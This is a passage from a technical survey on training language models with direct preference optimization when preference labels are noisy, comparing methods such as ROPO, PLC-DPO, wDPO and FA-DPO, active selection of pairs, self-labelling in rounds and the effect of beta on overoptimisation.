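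Liang and colleagues add a second term to the loss, $\sigma(-m)$, which is the probability the student gives to the label being wrong. It never exceeds 1, whereas the DPO loss has no upper limit. As long as fewer than half the labels are flipped, this term alone is lowest when the student is certain of the better answer, whatever the noise rate. A correct label then has a loss of 0 and a wrong one a loss of 1, and they stay in that order unless the estimates are off by at least one half. The drawback is that a 55% preference also becomes a certainty, so the researchers keep a small share of the DPO loss:

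$$\ell_{\text{ROPO}} = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\big[-\log\sigma(m) + \alpha\,\sigma(-m)\big].$$

With $\alpha = 14$, the value in their main experiments, a pair's weight in the gradient falls from about 1 at a margin of zero to 0.39 at a margin of −3, where the student strongly disagrees with the label. Under DPO, the weight rises from 0.50 to 0.95 over the same range.

For any one student, the DPO loss and the new loss rank pairs in the same order, because both fall as the margin rises. The new loss can therefore improve detection only by changing what the student learns. It did so on TL;DR, where 60% of the fifth of pairs with the highest losses had flipped labels after training with the new loss, compared with about 34% after DPO. By the earlier calculation for a pool with 30% wrong labels, dropping a fifth of the pairs helps only if at least 40% of the dropped labels are wrong, a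 threshold that the new loss would meet and DPO would not.

### ROPO's cycle

ROPO, short for robust preference optimization, repeats three steps:

1. The student trains on the current pairs with the noise-tolerant loss.
2. The method computes every pair's loss and drops the 20% with the highest.
3. For each dropped pair, the student writes several new answers to the prompt. The method matches each original answer, as chosen, with each new answer, as rejected, and adds the candidate pair with the lowest loss.

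The third step keeps prompts that the filter would otherwise remove. It assumes the original answers are better than the student's own, which becomes less plausible as the student improves.

Liang and colleagues prove that alternating between training and filtering converges, because neither step can raise the average loss on the remaining pairs. The proof does not show that the removed labels were wrong, since a student model that removed every label contradicting its predictions would also reach a low loss, whether or not those predictions were correct.

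With 40% of labels flipped at random, ROPO's win rates fell by at most 3.4 points across two models and three datasets, while DPO's fell by up to 21.6. Extra rounds helped too. On TL;DR with 20% added flips, Llama-2-7B's win rate rose from 58.4% after one pass to 78.0% after three, whereas DPO's declined. An experiment with Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback added ROPO's parts one at a time:

| Method | No added flips | 20% added | 40% added |
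|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| Noise-tolerant loss | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| Loss and filtering | 89.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| Loss, filtering and new answers | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part of ROPO, but in these figures the loss raises the win rate more. At 40% added flips, the loss raises it by 3.7 points and filtering adds 1.7. Most of the protection therefore comes from learning less from disputed labels rather than removing them. The new answers help most when there are no added flips. ROPO also drops a fixed share of the pairs, which Liang and colleagues list as a limitation because a trainer rarely knows how many labels are wrong.

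### PLC-DPO: clean, flipped or tied

Dropping a wrong label wastes information, because knowing that a label is wrong reveals which answer is better. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) try to use that information by treating each label as clean, flipped or tied. A label is tied if it gives no useful indication of which answer is better, for example because the two are equally good.

Training starts with ordinary DPO, which takes up the first 7% of the run in the main experiments. The method then measures how many standard deviations each pair's margin lies above or below a running average, and turns the result into three weights that add up to one. A margin above the average favours "clean", a margin below it favours "flipped", and the weight on "tied" shrinks as the margin moves away from the average. The loss mixes three parts in these proportions:

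- the ordinary DPO loss, for clean
- the DPO loss with the two answers swapped, for flipped
- $\log(1+e^{|m|})$, which pushes the margin towards zero, for tied.

When no weight dominates, the pair gets mostly the ordinary DPO loss.

Because the method compares margins with the average, it can reverse a label even when the margin is positive, meaning the student prefers the answer marked as chosen. For example, if the average margin is 2, the standard deviation is 1 and the three starting weights are equal, a pair with a margin of 1 gets a flip weight of about 0.91. In one test with only 5% added flips, "flipped" had the largest weight for 26% of pairs. Cho and colleagues warn that the weights only guide training and don't establish which labels are wrong.

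They compared several methods with ordinary DPO on the same data, using a Skywork reward model as the judge, so 50 means a draw. Over 57 combinations of training dataset, student and test set, PLC-DPO had a mean win rate of 60.5. The next-best method was rDPO, which corrects the loss for an assumed flip rate, with 55.5. The averages for each dataset differ a good deal:

| Training data | Combinations | PLC-DPO | rDPO | ROPO |
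|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 21 | 60.7 | 45.4 | 59.6 |
| HH-Golden | 15 | 74.3 | 78.9 | 39.0 |
| Nectar-60k | 14 | 50.6 | 49.2 | 34.6 |
| ORPO-mix-40k | 7 | 50.2 | 48.1 | 48.9 |
| All | 57 | 60.5 | 55.5 | 46.7 |

rDPO ranks second because of its result on HH-Golden, which pairs HH-RLHF prompts with better "chosen" answers. PLC-DPO leads ROPO by only 1.1 points on UltraFeedback and barely beats DPO on the last two datasets. ROPO did badly on two datasets, and its worst single result was 12.7. Losing a fifth of mostly good pairs is unlikely to explain a drop that large. Cho and colleagues also trained every method for a single pass, whereas extra passes had helped ROPO a lot in its own tests.

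None of these 57 results involves added label flips. When the researchers randomly flipped 30% of the labels, PLC-DPO scored 72.3 on Nectar-60k and 69.5 on ORPO-mix-40k, compared with 69.3 and 68.7 for ROPO. At 20%, the two methods tied on Nectar-60k and ROPO led by 1.5 points on ORPO-mix-40k. PLC-DPO led by 5 to 11 points on Vicuna, a test of 80 prompts, but each of those scores has a margin of error of about 11 points. PLC-DPO therefore avoids ROPO's losses on clean data, but the two do about equally well with many random flips.

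Removing one part at a time showed that the flipped state and the cautious start matter most. With a 1.5-billion-parameter student, the full method averaged 59.0 on four test sets. The average fell to 57.6 without the tied state and 51.6 without the flipped state. Without the cautious start (the warm-up and the gate that holds back uncertain corrections), it fell to 48.9, slightly worse than DPO.

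### Drop, flip, soften or reweight

wDPO makes fewer corrections than PLC-DPO and drops nothing. After the first 30% of training, it picks the few pairs in each batch with the most negative margins and mixes some of the swapped-label loss into theirs. It then softens the largest losses, pulling those above the 70th percentile part of the way down to that level. Used alone, the softening helped more than the partial flips. A larger flip budget lowered performance, because the method started to reverse pairs that were only difficult.

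Liu and colleagues tested wDPO on PKU-SafeRLHF with randomly flipped labels. With 30% added flips, the wDPO-trained model had a win rate of 55.1%, as judged by GPT-4.1 mini, compared with 41.8% for DPO. Without added flips, wDPO's lead was larger, at 59.9% to 44.2%, although Cleanlab flagged only 1.44% of the dataset's labels as possible errors. Since there may be few wrong labels to correct, much of the gain probably comes from limiting the influence of difficult or close pairs.

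In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) use a small network to give every pair a weight between 0 and 1, based on the difference and the sum of the two answers' implicit rewards. To train this network without trusted labels, they translate prompts into Chinese and back into English, then adjust the weights so that the student's confident preferences stay the same for the reworded prompts.

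When 20% of the TL;DR labels were randomly flipped, correct labels got an average weight of 0.72 and flipped ones 0.33. When 40% of the HH-RLHF labels were flipped, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the network barely distinguished the two groups. A simpler rule, which uses $\sigma(m)$ as the weight, did about as well in some settings but much worse in others. A student can also be consistent but inaccurate, for example if it always prefers the longer answer however the prompt is worded.

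*Learning from Noisy Preferences* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Semi-DPO, a method that uses the student's own labels in image generation. In a pair of pictures, one may be more beautiful and the other may match the prompt better, but the dataset records only an overall winner. Semi-DPO first trains the student on pairs where the same picture is better on these qualities. It then uses the student to relabel the conflicting pairs, and repeats the process.

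| Method | Sign of a suspect pair | What the method does with it | Errors in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROPO | One of the highest losses | Drops it and builds a new pair | Random flips |
| PLC-DPO | Margin below the running average | Flips it, or pushes its margin towards zero | Mainly random flips; also added ties and existing noise |
| wDPO | Very negative margin or high loss | Partly flips a few, softens the rest | Random flips and existing noise |
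| Meta-reweighted DPO | Judgement of a small network | Lowers its weight | Random flips |
| Semi-DPO | Conflict between kinds of quality | Gives it the student's label | Existing conflicts |

This kind of check is well suited to random label flips because they are independent of the student model's predictions. Systematic errors are harder to detect because the student can learn them as a common pattern.

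### When the student shares the annotator's mistakes

Suppose a pool has 1,000 pairs, 300 of them with the wrong label. A student that has learned the right pattern disputes 240 of the wrong labels and 70 of the right ones. Dropping these 310 pairs leaves 690, of which 60, or 8.7%, are wrong. Now suppose the student has absorbed the annotator's bias, so it disputes only 60 of the wrong labels, along with 70 right ones. That leaves 870 pairs, of which 240, or 27.6%, are wrong. Flipping the disputed labels instead keeps all 1,000 pairs but leaves more wrong labels in both cases:

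| What the student has learned | Wrong after dropping | Wrong after flipping |
|---|---|---|
| The right pattern | 60 of 690 (8.7%) | 130 of 1,000 (13.0%) |
| The annotator's bias | 240 of 870 (27.6%) | 310 of 1,000 (31.0%) |

In the first case, flipping is slightly better than dropping if the remaining errors are random, because the extra pairs outweigh the higher error rate. In the second, flipping leaves more wrong labels than before, because fewer than half of the disputed labels were wrong.

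The filter can lower the overall error rate while removing every correct label on one kind of pair. Suppose the annotator favours long answers, and in 300 of the pairs the longer answer is worse. The annotator gets 240 of these wrong and 60 right. A student with the same bias disagrees with the 60 correct labels, which can be most of the 70 correct labels it disagrees with overall. After filtering, every remaining label on this kind of pair is wrong, although the overall error rate has fallen from 30% to 27.6%. The next round starts from that bias and has no examples left to correct it.

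Cho and colleagues looked for this self-confirmation after flipping 20% of labels at random. A flipped pair had a higher flip weight than an unflipped one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The weights averaged 0.473 for flipped pairs and 0.197 for unflipped pairs. Because unflipped pairs were four times as common, they still received over 60% of the total flip weight, though some of them were probably mislabelled to begin with. Extending the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training barely changed the 73%, so early corrections don't seem to make mistakes permanent when flips are random.

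The flip weights also predicted where a reward model would disagree with the dataset's labels, with 78% accuracy by the same measure. This reward model is also the judge in the main experiments, although Cho and colleagues call it independent. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge instead, PLC-DPO led ROPO by only 56.75 to 56.5 on 200 AlpacaEval 2 questions.

Detection was much worse in another test, called hard-pair corruption. With 5% of labels flipped, a flipped pair had a higher flip weight than an unflipped one only 29% of the time, so the student usually rated the false labels as more reliable than the rest. This could happen if the student already ranked those pairs in the wrong order, because the flipped labels would then match its ranking. With 30% flipped, the figure was 59%. The researchers acknowledge that the margin may mislead when the student and its reference model share systematic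 errors.

Xu and colleagues more directly tested errors that follow a rule. They built an artificial annotator that flipped labels according to features of the pair, such as answer length, so the same kinds of pair were repeatedly mislabelled. With a 1-billion-parameter student on UltraFeedback, ROPO's pairwise accuracy fell from 70.8% without flips to 54.1% when the rule flipped 40% of the labels. DPO's fell from 68.2% to 51.9%, so ROPO offered almost no extra protection. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama student at the same flip rate, ROPO's win rate was 50.3%, below DPO's 56.1%.

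The paper's own method, FA-DPO, stayed at 70.8% accuracy with the smaller student. It uses the earlier formula for how random flips change a preference, but learns to predict a separate flip probability $\varepsilon$ for each pair from the pair's features. In these tests, it predicted flips from answer length alone, and answer length was one of the features used to create the artificial flips. Someone training on real labels may not know which features predict an annotator's errors.

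Even with the right features, the labels alone aren't enough to determine whether the annotator is wrong. Let $p$ be the student's probability that the answer marked as chosen is truly better. If $p = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a label favours that answer with probability $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$. If $p = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.8$, the probability is also 0.74. The same labels therefore fit both a case where the answer is probably better and the annotator is usually right, and a case where the answer is probably worse and the annotator is usually wrong. FA-DPO chooses between these explanations using what the student learns early in training. Its proof that the flip predictor converges assumes that the student's preferences are already accurate. If the student has picked up the annotator's bias by then, FA-DPO will choose the wrong explanation.

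Labels from a more reliable source can help identify the wrong ones. *DeDPO* (2026), a paper on image generation, warns that simply adding machine-made labels to human ones biases training, and proposes an estimator that combines the two without that bias. More reliable labels may add little when the errors are random flips. Qu and colleagues compared their rewording check with a version that learned its weights from trusted comparisons, and that version had a better balance of wins over losses in only one of six settings. Reliable labels could help more with systematic errors, where the student's confident and consistent judgements may repeat the annotator's mistakes.

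## Does choosing new pairs in rounds beat choosing them at random?

A trainer can add to a pool of labels in rounds by generating new answers with the current policy, having an annotator label new pairs, or both. Studies that train in rounds often report large gains, but most change several things at once, so the choice of pairs may account for only a small part of the gain.

### One loop, three changes

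A typical round has five steps:

1. Generate: the current policy writes two or more answers to each prompt in a batch.
2. Score: a rule gives each pair of answers a number, such as the size of its implicit reward margin.
3. Select: the trainer keeps the highest-scoring pairs.
4. Label: an annotator marks the better answer in each of them.
5. Train: the policy learns from the new pairs, alone or together with earlier ones.

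The next round starts with the updated policy. If labels cost money, the trainer selects pairs before they are labelled, so the selection rule can't use the labels. If a reward model or the policy itself supplies labels for almost nothing, labelling can come first, and the trainer can then pair the best of several answers with the worst.

This loop differs in three ways from one round of training on a random sample from a fixed dataset. The policy trains on answers it would write now. The model that scores the pairs has learned from earlier rounds, and often the reference model has too. The pairs are also no longer chosen at random. To measure the effect of the choice alone, a study needs a control that runs the same loop with the same number of labels but picks pairs at random.

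### Choosing which labels to buy

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, ran such a control. Their policies, with about 800 million parameters, completed film reviews or summarised Reddit posts. In each round, the policy wrote a pair of answers to each of several thousand prompts, the researchers kept 128 pairs, and GPT-4 labelled them. They compared random selection with three rules:

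- Entropy favours prompts where the policy is least sure what to write. It is the average of $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over eight sampled answers.
- Certainty favours pairs with a large implicit reward margin in either direction.
- The hybrid rule makes a shortlist of prompts by entropy, then picks pairs from it by certainty.

After collecting labels for each batch, the researchers reset the policy to its starting weights and trained it on all the labels collected so far. This takes more computation, but the runs then differ only in which pairs were labelled. The table shows win rates in per cent, judged by GPT-4 and averaged over nine random seeds. The opponent was the starting policy for reviews and a human-written summary for Reddit posts.

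| Task | Labels | Random | Entropy | Certainty | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 128 | 67 | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| Film reviews | 256 | 76 | 74 | 82 | 81 |
| Film reviews | 512 | 84 | 84 | 87 | 89 |
| Film reviews | 768 | 88 | 89 | 90 | 92 |
| Reddit summaries | 128 | 51 | 51 | 52 | 53 |
| Reddit summaries | 256 | 55 | 57 | 56 | 55 |
| Reddit summaries | 384 | 55 | 56 | 58 | 59 |
| Reddit summaries | 512 | 56 | 58 | 60 | 59 |

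After the first round, choosing pairs by certainty beat random selection by 1 to 6 points, with standard errors of about 1 point. On summaries, it reached 56% with 256 labels, while random selection needed 512. No selection rule helped much in the first round. Pairs couldn't be ranked by certainty then, because every implicit margin starts at zero.

Selecting by certainty favours pairs with large margins, the opposite of the small-margin selection that worked best for Yang and colleagues, whose policy had already learned from 10,000 pairs. Muldrew and colleagues expected large margins to reveal pairs that the policy confidently ranks in the wrong order, and found many in their certainty batches.

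They also argue that DPO gives such pairs a high weight in the gradient. The reset weakens this explanation because it returns every margin to zero and every weight to one half. The pairs could still be useful because they contradict what the policy learned from the earlier labels, and their weight would rise again as the policy relearned those labels. In a smaller experiment without the reset, selecting by certainty also beat random selection.

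All this depends on a reliable annotator. The researchers chose GPT-4 because it gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time when asked twice about the same 50 pairs, compared with about 60% for GPT-3.5. If each verdict is wrong independently and at a fixed rate, these figures imply error rates of about 5% and 28%.

The annotator's error rate matters a great deal for a rule that selects pairs where the label contradicts the policy. Suppose the policy ranks 20% of its large-margin pairs wrongly. About 17% of the labels that contradict it are false if the annotator errs 5% of the time, but 61% are false if the annotator errs 28% of the time. With the less accurate annotator, the rule would mostly collect the annotator's mistakes instead of the policy's, and DPO would give those labels the highest weights.

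### Which rankings are still in doubt?

A pair can have a large margin and still tell the trainer nothing new. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, propose a rule that spends labels only where the ranking remains unclear. Their reward model is linear. A vector $z$ describes the difference between the two answers in a pair, and the estimated margin is $z^\top\hat\theta$, where $\hat\theta$ holds the model's current weights. Around this estimate they compute a confidence interval that extends $D(z)$ to either side. The next label goes to the pair with the largest

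$$D(z) - |z^\top\hat\theta|,$$

which is the amount by which the interval still has to shrink before it excludes zero. A negative value means that the ranking is already clear. Three made-up pairs show how this differs from older rules:

| Pair | Estimated margin | $D(z)$ | Confidence interval | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.5 to 1.1 | 0.5 |
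| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 |

Choosing the pair with the widest interval selects A, although A's ranking is already clear. Uncertainty sampling, which chooses the pair with the smallest estimated margin, selects C, although there is little left to learn about it. Zhao and Jun's rule selects B.

They prove that the difference can be large. Suppose there are $d$ unrelated kinds of pair, all with a true margin of 1 except one, whose margin is a small number $\epsilon$. A width-based rule spreads its labels almost evenly and needs about $d/\epsilon^2$ of them, while the new rule needs about $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With $d = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. The close pair needs many labels because the annotator picks its better answer only 52.5% of the time. The proof assumes that the trainer can ask about the same pair repeatedly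 and that the better answer is always more likely to win. An annotator with systematic errors would break the second assumption, and repeated questions would then reinforce the mistake.

The main experiment used HH-RLHF. A frozen Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters turned the answers into vectors, and the researchers trained only a linear scoring layer on top, adding 50 labels at a time. Over 50 runs with different splits of the data, their rule for choosing pairs gave higher average accuracy on held-out pairs than random selection and four other rules.

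Of those rules, D-optimal design, which picks the pairs that most reduce the overall uncertainty about the weights, did well early and then improved little. Uncertainty sampling lagged at first but almost caught up with the new rule by the end. Zhao and Jun explain that D-optimal design doesn't use the labels it collects, whereas uncertainty sampling adapts to them. Early on, though, the estimated margins are rough, so a small estimated margin doesn't reliably show that a pair is close.

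This experiment tests pairwise accuracy on a fixed set of answers. Zhao and Jun also had each reward model choose the best of eight answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had written to each of 1,000 prompts, and two larger reward models judged the choices. The results favoured the new rule over all five alternatives at every label budget, but some confidence intervals included zero. They did not train a policy with any of these reward models, so the gain is in choosing answers, and its effect on a model that writes them is untested.

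### When the policy labels its own pairs

A trainer who can't afford new labels can use the policy to generate them. *SeRA* (Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues, 2025) starts with a round of ordinary training on the full dataset. Each later round keeps the 70% of original pairs with the largest positive implicit margins. The policy also writes several new answers to each prompt, and the answers with the highest and lowest implicit rewards become the chosen and rejected ones. The new pairs with the largest margins make up the other 30% of the training set.

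This method is open to the self-confirmation described in the last section, since the policy chooses its own training data and writes some of the labels. As a safeguard, Ko and colleagues average what the last two rounds taught. In round $t$, an answer's score is

$$r_t(x,y) = (1-\gamma)\log\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y\mid x)} + \gamma\log\frac{\pi_{t-2}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{t-3}(y\mid x)},$$

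where $\pi_t$ is the policy after round $t$ and $\gamma = 0.3$. If the last round raised an answer's log-probability by 2 and the round before lowered it by 1, the score is $0.7 \times 2 - 0.3 \times 1 = 1.1$ instead of 2. A quirk that the policy picked up in a single round therefore counts for less.

The formula offers only mild protection. It needs two completed rounds, so in a three-round run it applies only to the last one. It changed few of the selected pairs in that round, and it would not correct a mistake that both earlier rounds had reinforced.

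For a student with 1.1 billion parameters, Ko and colleagues report results that help separate the three changes. Claude 3 was the judge, and the figures are win rates in per cent:

| Training | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, one stage | 56.7 | 59.7 |
| DPO in rounds | 63.0 | 59.6 |
| Rounds and selection from the original pairs | 65.4 | 61.0 |
| Rounds, selection and new answers | 66.1 | 62.7 |

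Training in rounds accounts for 6.3 of the 9.4 points gained on HH-RLHF but adds nothing on TL;DR. Selection adds 2.4 points on HH-RLHF and 1.4 on TL;DR, and new answers add 0.7 and 1.7. The main comparisons don't include a random 70% of the pairs, so part of the selection gain could come from less training, as with the confidence filters of Afzali and colleagues.

Choosing again in each round also mattered little. The sets selected in the second and third rounds had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.90 (the number of pairs in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them). Each set contained 70% of the data, so the two had about 95% of their pairs in common. Choosing once, after the first round, might have worked almost as well.

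When Ko and colleagues flipped 20% or 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback at random, their method's lead over DPO grew. They didn't test systematic labelling errors.

He, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL*, provide a cleaner test of selection, though for images. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, on 50,000 human-labelled pairs. It then drew eight images for each new prompt and ranked them by its own implicit reward. In one version, the researchers paired the best image with the worst. In the other, they paired two of the eight at random. Both versions started from the same model and used its own labels. Three automatic scorers judged the results:

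| | ImageReward | Aesthetics | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the round | 0.0715 | 5.42 | 26.38 |
| After, random pairs | 0.1055 | 5.44 | 26.40 |
| After, best against worst | 0.1137 | 5.46 | 26.49 |

Best-worst pairing beat random pairing on all three scorers, but the size of its advantage varied. Random pairs achieved 81% of its gain on ImageReward, half on aesthetics and 18% on HPSv2. The paper gives no margins of error for these small differences. The advantage may also come partly from more accurate labels, since the model is more likely to label a pair correctly when the gap between the two images is wide.

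He and colleagues normally mix human-labelled pairs into every round. When they left these pairs out of the second round, ImageReward rose from 0.1137 to 0.1564, but with them it reached 0.1729. PickScore, a third measure of human preference, fell from 20.89 to 20.86 without the human-labelled pairs and rose to 20.95 with them.

The researchers give two reasons. The model overfitted to pairs it was confident about, so images generated from different random starting points began to look alike while its own reward scores inflated. It also became worse at telling good images from bad ones, which made its labels less accurate. The human pairs limit both problems because their labels don't change with the model. Ko and colleagues similarly found that a mix of original and self-written pairs worked better than either alone. Their model's win rate rose as they added new pairs up to twice the size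 of the original dataset, then fell slightly at three times, possibly because of bias or repetition.

### More rounds, longer answers

Training in rounds can help even when the selection rule stays the same. In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) had a policy write its own prompts and several answers to each. They ranked the answers with PairRM and always paired the best with the worst. They kept the total number of pairs constant while varying the number of rounds. More rounds with fewer pairs in each gave a higher peak score and steadier training, although the benefit became marginal once the rounds were small enough. They credit the improvement to the newer answers and the updated reference model. They didn't compare best-worst pairing with random pairing, so the experiment doesn't show whether choosing pairs this way helped.

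They also measured the effect of fresher answers within a single round. They trained one Mistral-7B policy on UltraFeedback's answers and another on its own answers to the same prompts, and used PairRM to rank both sets. Training on the policy's own answers raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 16.4% to 25.2%, but the length-controlled rate only from 20.8% to 23.7%. The average answer also grew from 1,623 to 2,198 characters, and controlling for length removes about two-thirds of the apparent gain.

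Answers grew so much longer over further rounds that their length held back improvement. Shen and colleagues suspect this happened because a policy's own answers are so similar to each other. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between chosen and rejected answers was 0.86 for self-written pairs and 0.64 for UltraFeedback's. PairRM has trouble ranking such similar answers, but DPO still trains the policy to favour the chosen one over the rejected one. If PairRM is even slightly biased towards length, that bias could decide many of these close comparisons. The policy would then write longer answers in the next round, and PairRM would again choose among the longer ones.

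Their remedy is to change the loss. Let $s_\theta$ be the policy's log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, and $s_{\text{ref}}$ the same difference under the reference model. In this notation, DPO's implicit reward margin is $\beta(s_\theta - s_{\text{ref}})$. Shen and colleagues change the loss to

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(s_\theta - (1+\alpha)\,s_{\text{ref}})\big), \qquad \alpha > 0,$$

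and add a term that rewards imitation of the chosen answer. The change gives more weight to pairs whose chosen answer the reference model already found more likely. Long answers usually have lower log-probabilities, because each extra token lowers the total, so these tend to be pairs with a shorter chosen answer.

With Llama-3-8B, the length-controlled win rate was 46.2%, compared with 38.8% for SPPO, another method that trains in rounds, and the answers were slightly shorter. With Mistral-7B, the answers were 260 characters longer, and the lead shrank from 6.8 points on the raw win rate to 1.1 with length control. The change in the loss therefore didn't solve the length problem for every model.

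The choice of pairs could reduce or increase length growth. In Ko and colleagues' experiments with UltraFeedback, selecting pairs by implicit margin produced a weaker correlation between an answer's length and its implicit reward than no selection or two other rules did. A rule that Zhang, Wang and colleagues propose in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* could have the opposite effect. It scores a pair by the rejected answer's log-probability minus the chosen one's, without adjusting for length, so it would tend to favour pairs with a long chosen answer.

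Zhang and colleagues designed the rule mainly to save computation. They group similar prompts, generate answers to a few from each group, and return more often to groups that produce high scores. They report that this matches training on all the data with a third of the computation. The rule also favours labels that contradict the policy's own ranking, so with a weak annotator it could collect false labels in the same way as certainty selection.

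### How much of the gain comes from the choice?

The studies differ in what they hold constant:

| Study | Comparison | What it isolates | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muldrew and colleagues | Same loop with random pairs | Choice of pairs | 1 to 6 points of win rate after the first round |
| Zhao and Jun | Same number of labels on random pairs | Choice of pairs, for a reward model | Higher pairwise accuracy |
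| He and colleagues | Two random images from the same eight | Choice within a prompt | 19% to 82% of one round's gain |
| Ko and colleagues | Top 70% of pairs against all of them | Choice and amount of data together | 1.4 to 2.4 points of win rate |
| Shen and colleagues | Many small rounds against a few large ones | Number of rounds | Higher peak score |

In this group of studies, only Muldrew and colleagues train a language model in rounds and compare chosen pairs with random ones throughout. Chosen pairs did better, but the test used small models, fewer than 800 labels and an annotator that rarely contradicted itself. None of the studies made this comparison with a weak annotator, where selecting pairs for disagreement could do worse than selecting them at random.

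## Why does preference training overfit to unreliable comparisons, and can they be put to better use?

Ye and colleagues trained a student in rounds with a weak annotator. They tested different ways of using the labels but did not vary which pairs to label. DPO on the weak comparisons helped little or not at all, and sometimes made the student worse. The same kind of comparisons helped when the researchers used them to correct the student's example answers and then retrained it from the beginning.

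### Weak examples followed by weak comparisons

Studies of label noise usually corrupt only the preference labels. Ye and colleagues also used unreliable demonstrations, the example answers that a student model learns to imitate before preference training. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers, had it write demonstrations for new prompts, and trained a larger student on those demonstrations.

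The comparisons came from a second version of the small model with an added classification layer. It was trained to choose between a correct answer and a poorer one that the small model had generated partway through its training. In the experiment, it compared answers from a larger student model, whose mistakes may be quite different from the small model's. Both kinds of supervision came from the same underlying model, so they probably have some of the same errors.

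The tasks were GSM8K (school-level maths problems), BIRD (questions to answer by writing a database query) and SaferPaca (everyday instructions mixed with unsafe requests that a model should refuse). The last column gives the approximate range that covers every score the paper plots for the two methods over successive rounds:

| Task | Annotator | Student | Measure | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
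| GSM8K | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B | Correct final answer | 35–38.5% |
| GSM8K | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B | Correct final answer | 66–72% |
| BIRD | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 70B | Query gives the right result | 36–44% |
| SaferPaca | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B | Win rate over reference answers, judged by GPT-4o | 59–67% |

Students trained by imitation alone outperformed their annotators in all four settings. They still did much worse than copies trained on correct demonstrations, because they had also learned the annotators' mistakes. The comparisons were meant to close some of that gap. In each round of DPO, the student wrote two answers to every prompt, the annotator picked one, and the student trained on that preference. This gave at most a slight gain in each setting.

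To find the cause, the researchers replaced the annotator with an oracle, a program that checks both answers against the correct one and always picks the better. With the oracle, DPO improved the GSM8K student whether it had started from all the weak demonstrations or only the correct ones. Good comparisons can therefore make up for some bad demonstrations. The researchers did not test good demonstrations with weak comparisons, which would show how much harm weak comparisons do on their own.

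### Overoptimisation and the role of β

Ye and colleagues attribute DPO's failure to overoptimisation, in which further training raises the reward learned from the labels while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on the gold model's labels. As they optimised against the proxy, the gold score rose at first and later fell.

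DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but the same thing happens. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it with DPO and two related methods, in models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the usual curve as humped, with performance rising and then falling as the policy moves away from the reference model. The standard measure of that movement is the KL divergence,

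$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[h_\theta(x,y)\big],$$

the average log-ratio of the answers that the policy itself writes.

In DPO, $\beta$ controls how far the policy moves. Recall that when 20% of the labels on one kind of pair are wrong, the pushes from right and wrong labels cancel once the implicit reward margin reaches $\log 4$, or 1.39. The margin is $\beta$ times the gap between the two log-ratios, so the gap at that point is $1.39/\beta$. If the annotator has a blind spot and mislabels 80% of such pairs, the gap is just as large in the wrong direction:

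| $\beta$ | Gap in log-ratios | Odds of the better answer, 20% of labels wrong | Odds of the better answer, 80% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.46 | 1.6 times higher | 1.6 times lower |
| 0.3 | 4.6 | 100 times higher | 100 times lower |
| 0.03 | 46 | $10^{20}$ times higher | $10^{20}$ times lower |

No real training run gets close to the last row, but a small $\beta$ lets the policy keep moving in that direction for as long as the run lasts. The table also shows that $\beta$ scales what the policy learns from correct and mistaken labels by the same amount, so raising it to limit the effect of the annotator's mistakes also limits learning from the correct labels.

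Ye and colleagues found this trade-off on GSM8K with the 7-billion-parameter student. With oracle comparisons, a smaller $\beta$ always gave better results, and the runs that moved furthest from the starting model gained most. With the weak annotator's comparisons, a small $\beta$ made the student worse than before DPO, and only a narrow range of large values improved it. But a large $\beta$ also prevents the large changes this student needed, because it had learned the annotator's errors in the first stage.

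The effects are modest. After four rounds, accuracy had changed by about −7.5% to +10% relative to the starting model. For a student that solves 36% of the problems, a relative gain of 10% is 3.6 percentage points.

The researchers also tried a mixture in which the oracle labelled half of the comparisons and the weak annotator labelled the other half. As the share of weak comparisons rose from none to half to all, small values of $\beta$ did progressively worse. A mixture like this is more useful than you would expect from its average error rate. If the annotator is wrong 40% of the time, the mixture is wrong 20% of the time, and by the earlier formula for random flips each comparison is worth nine times as much as one from the annotator alone. Mixing can also offset the annotator's blind spots. If the annotator mislabels 80% of the pairs of some kind, the mixture mislabels 40%, so the average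 push on those pairs is in the right direction. This assumes that the oracle's labels are spread evenly over the kinds of pair.

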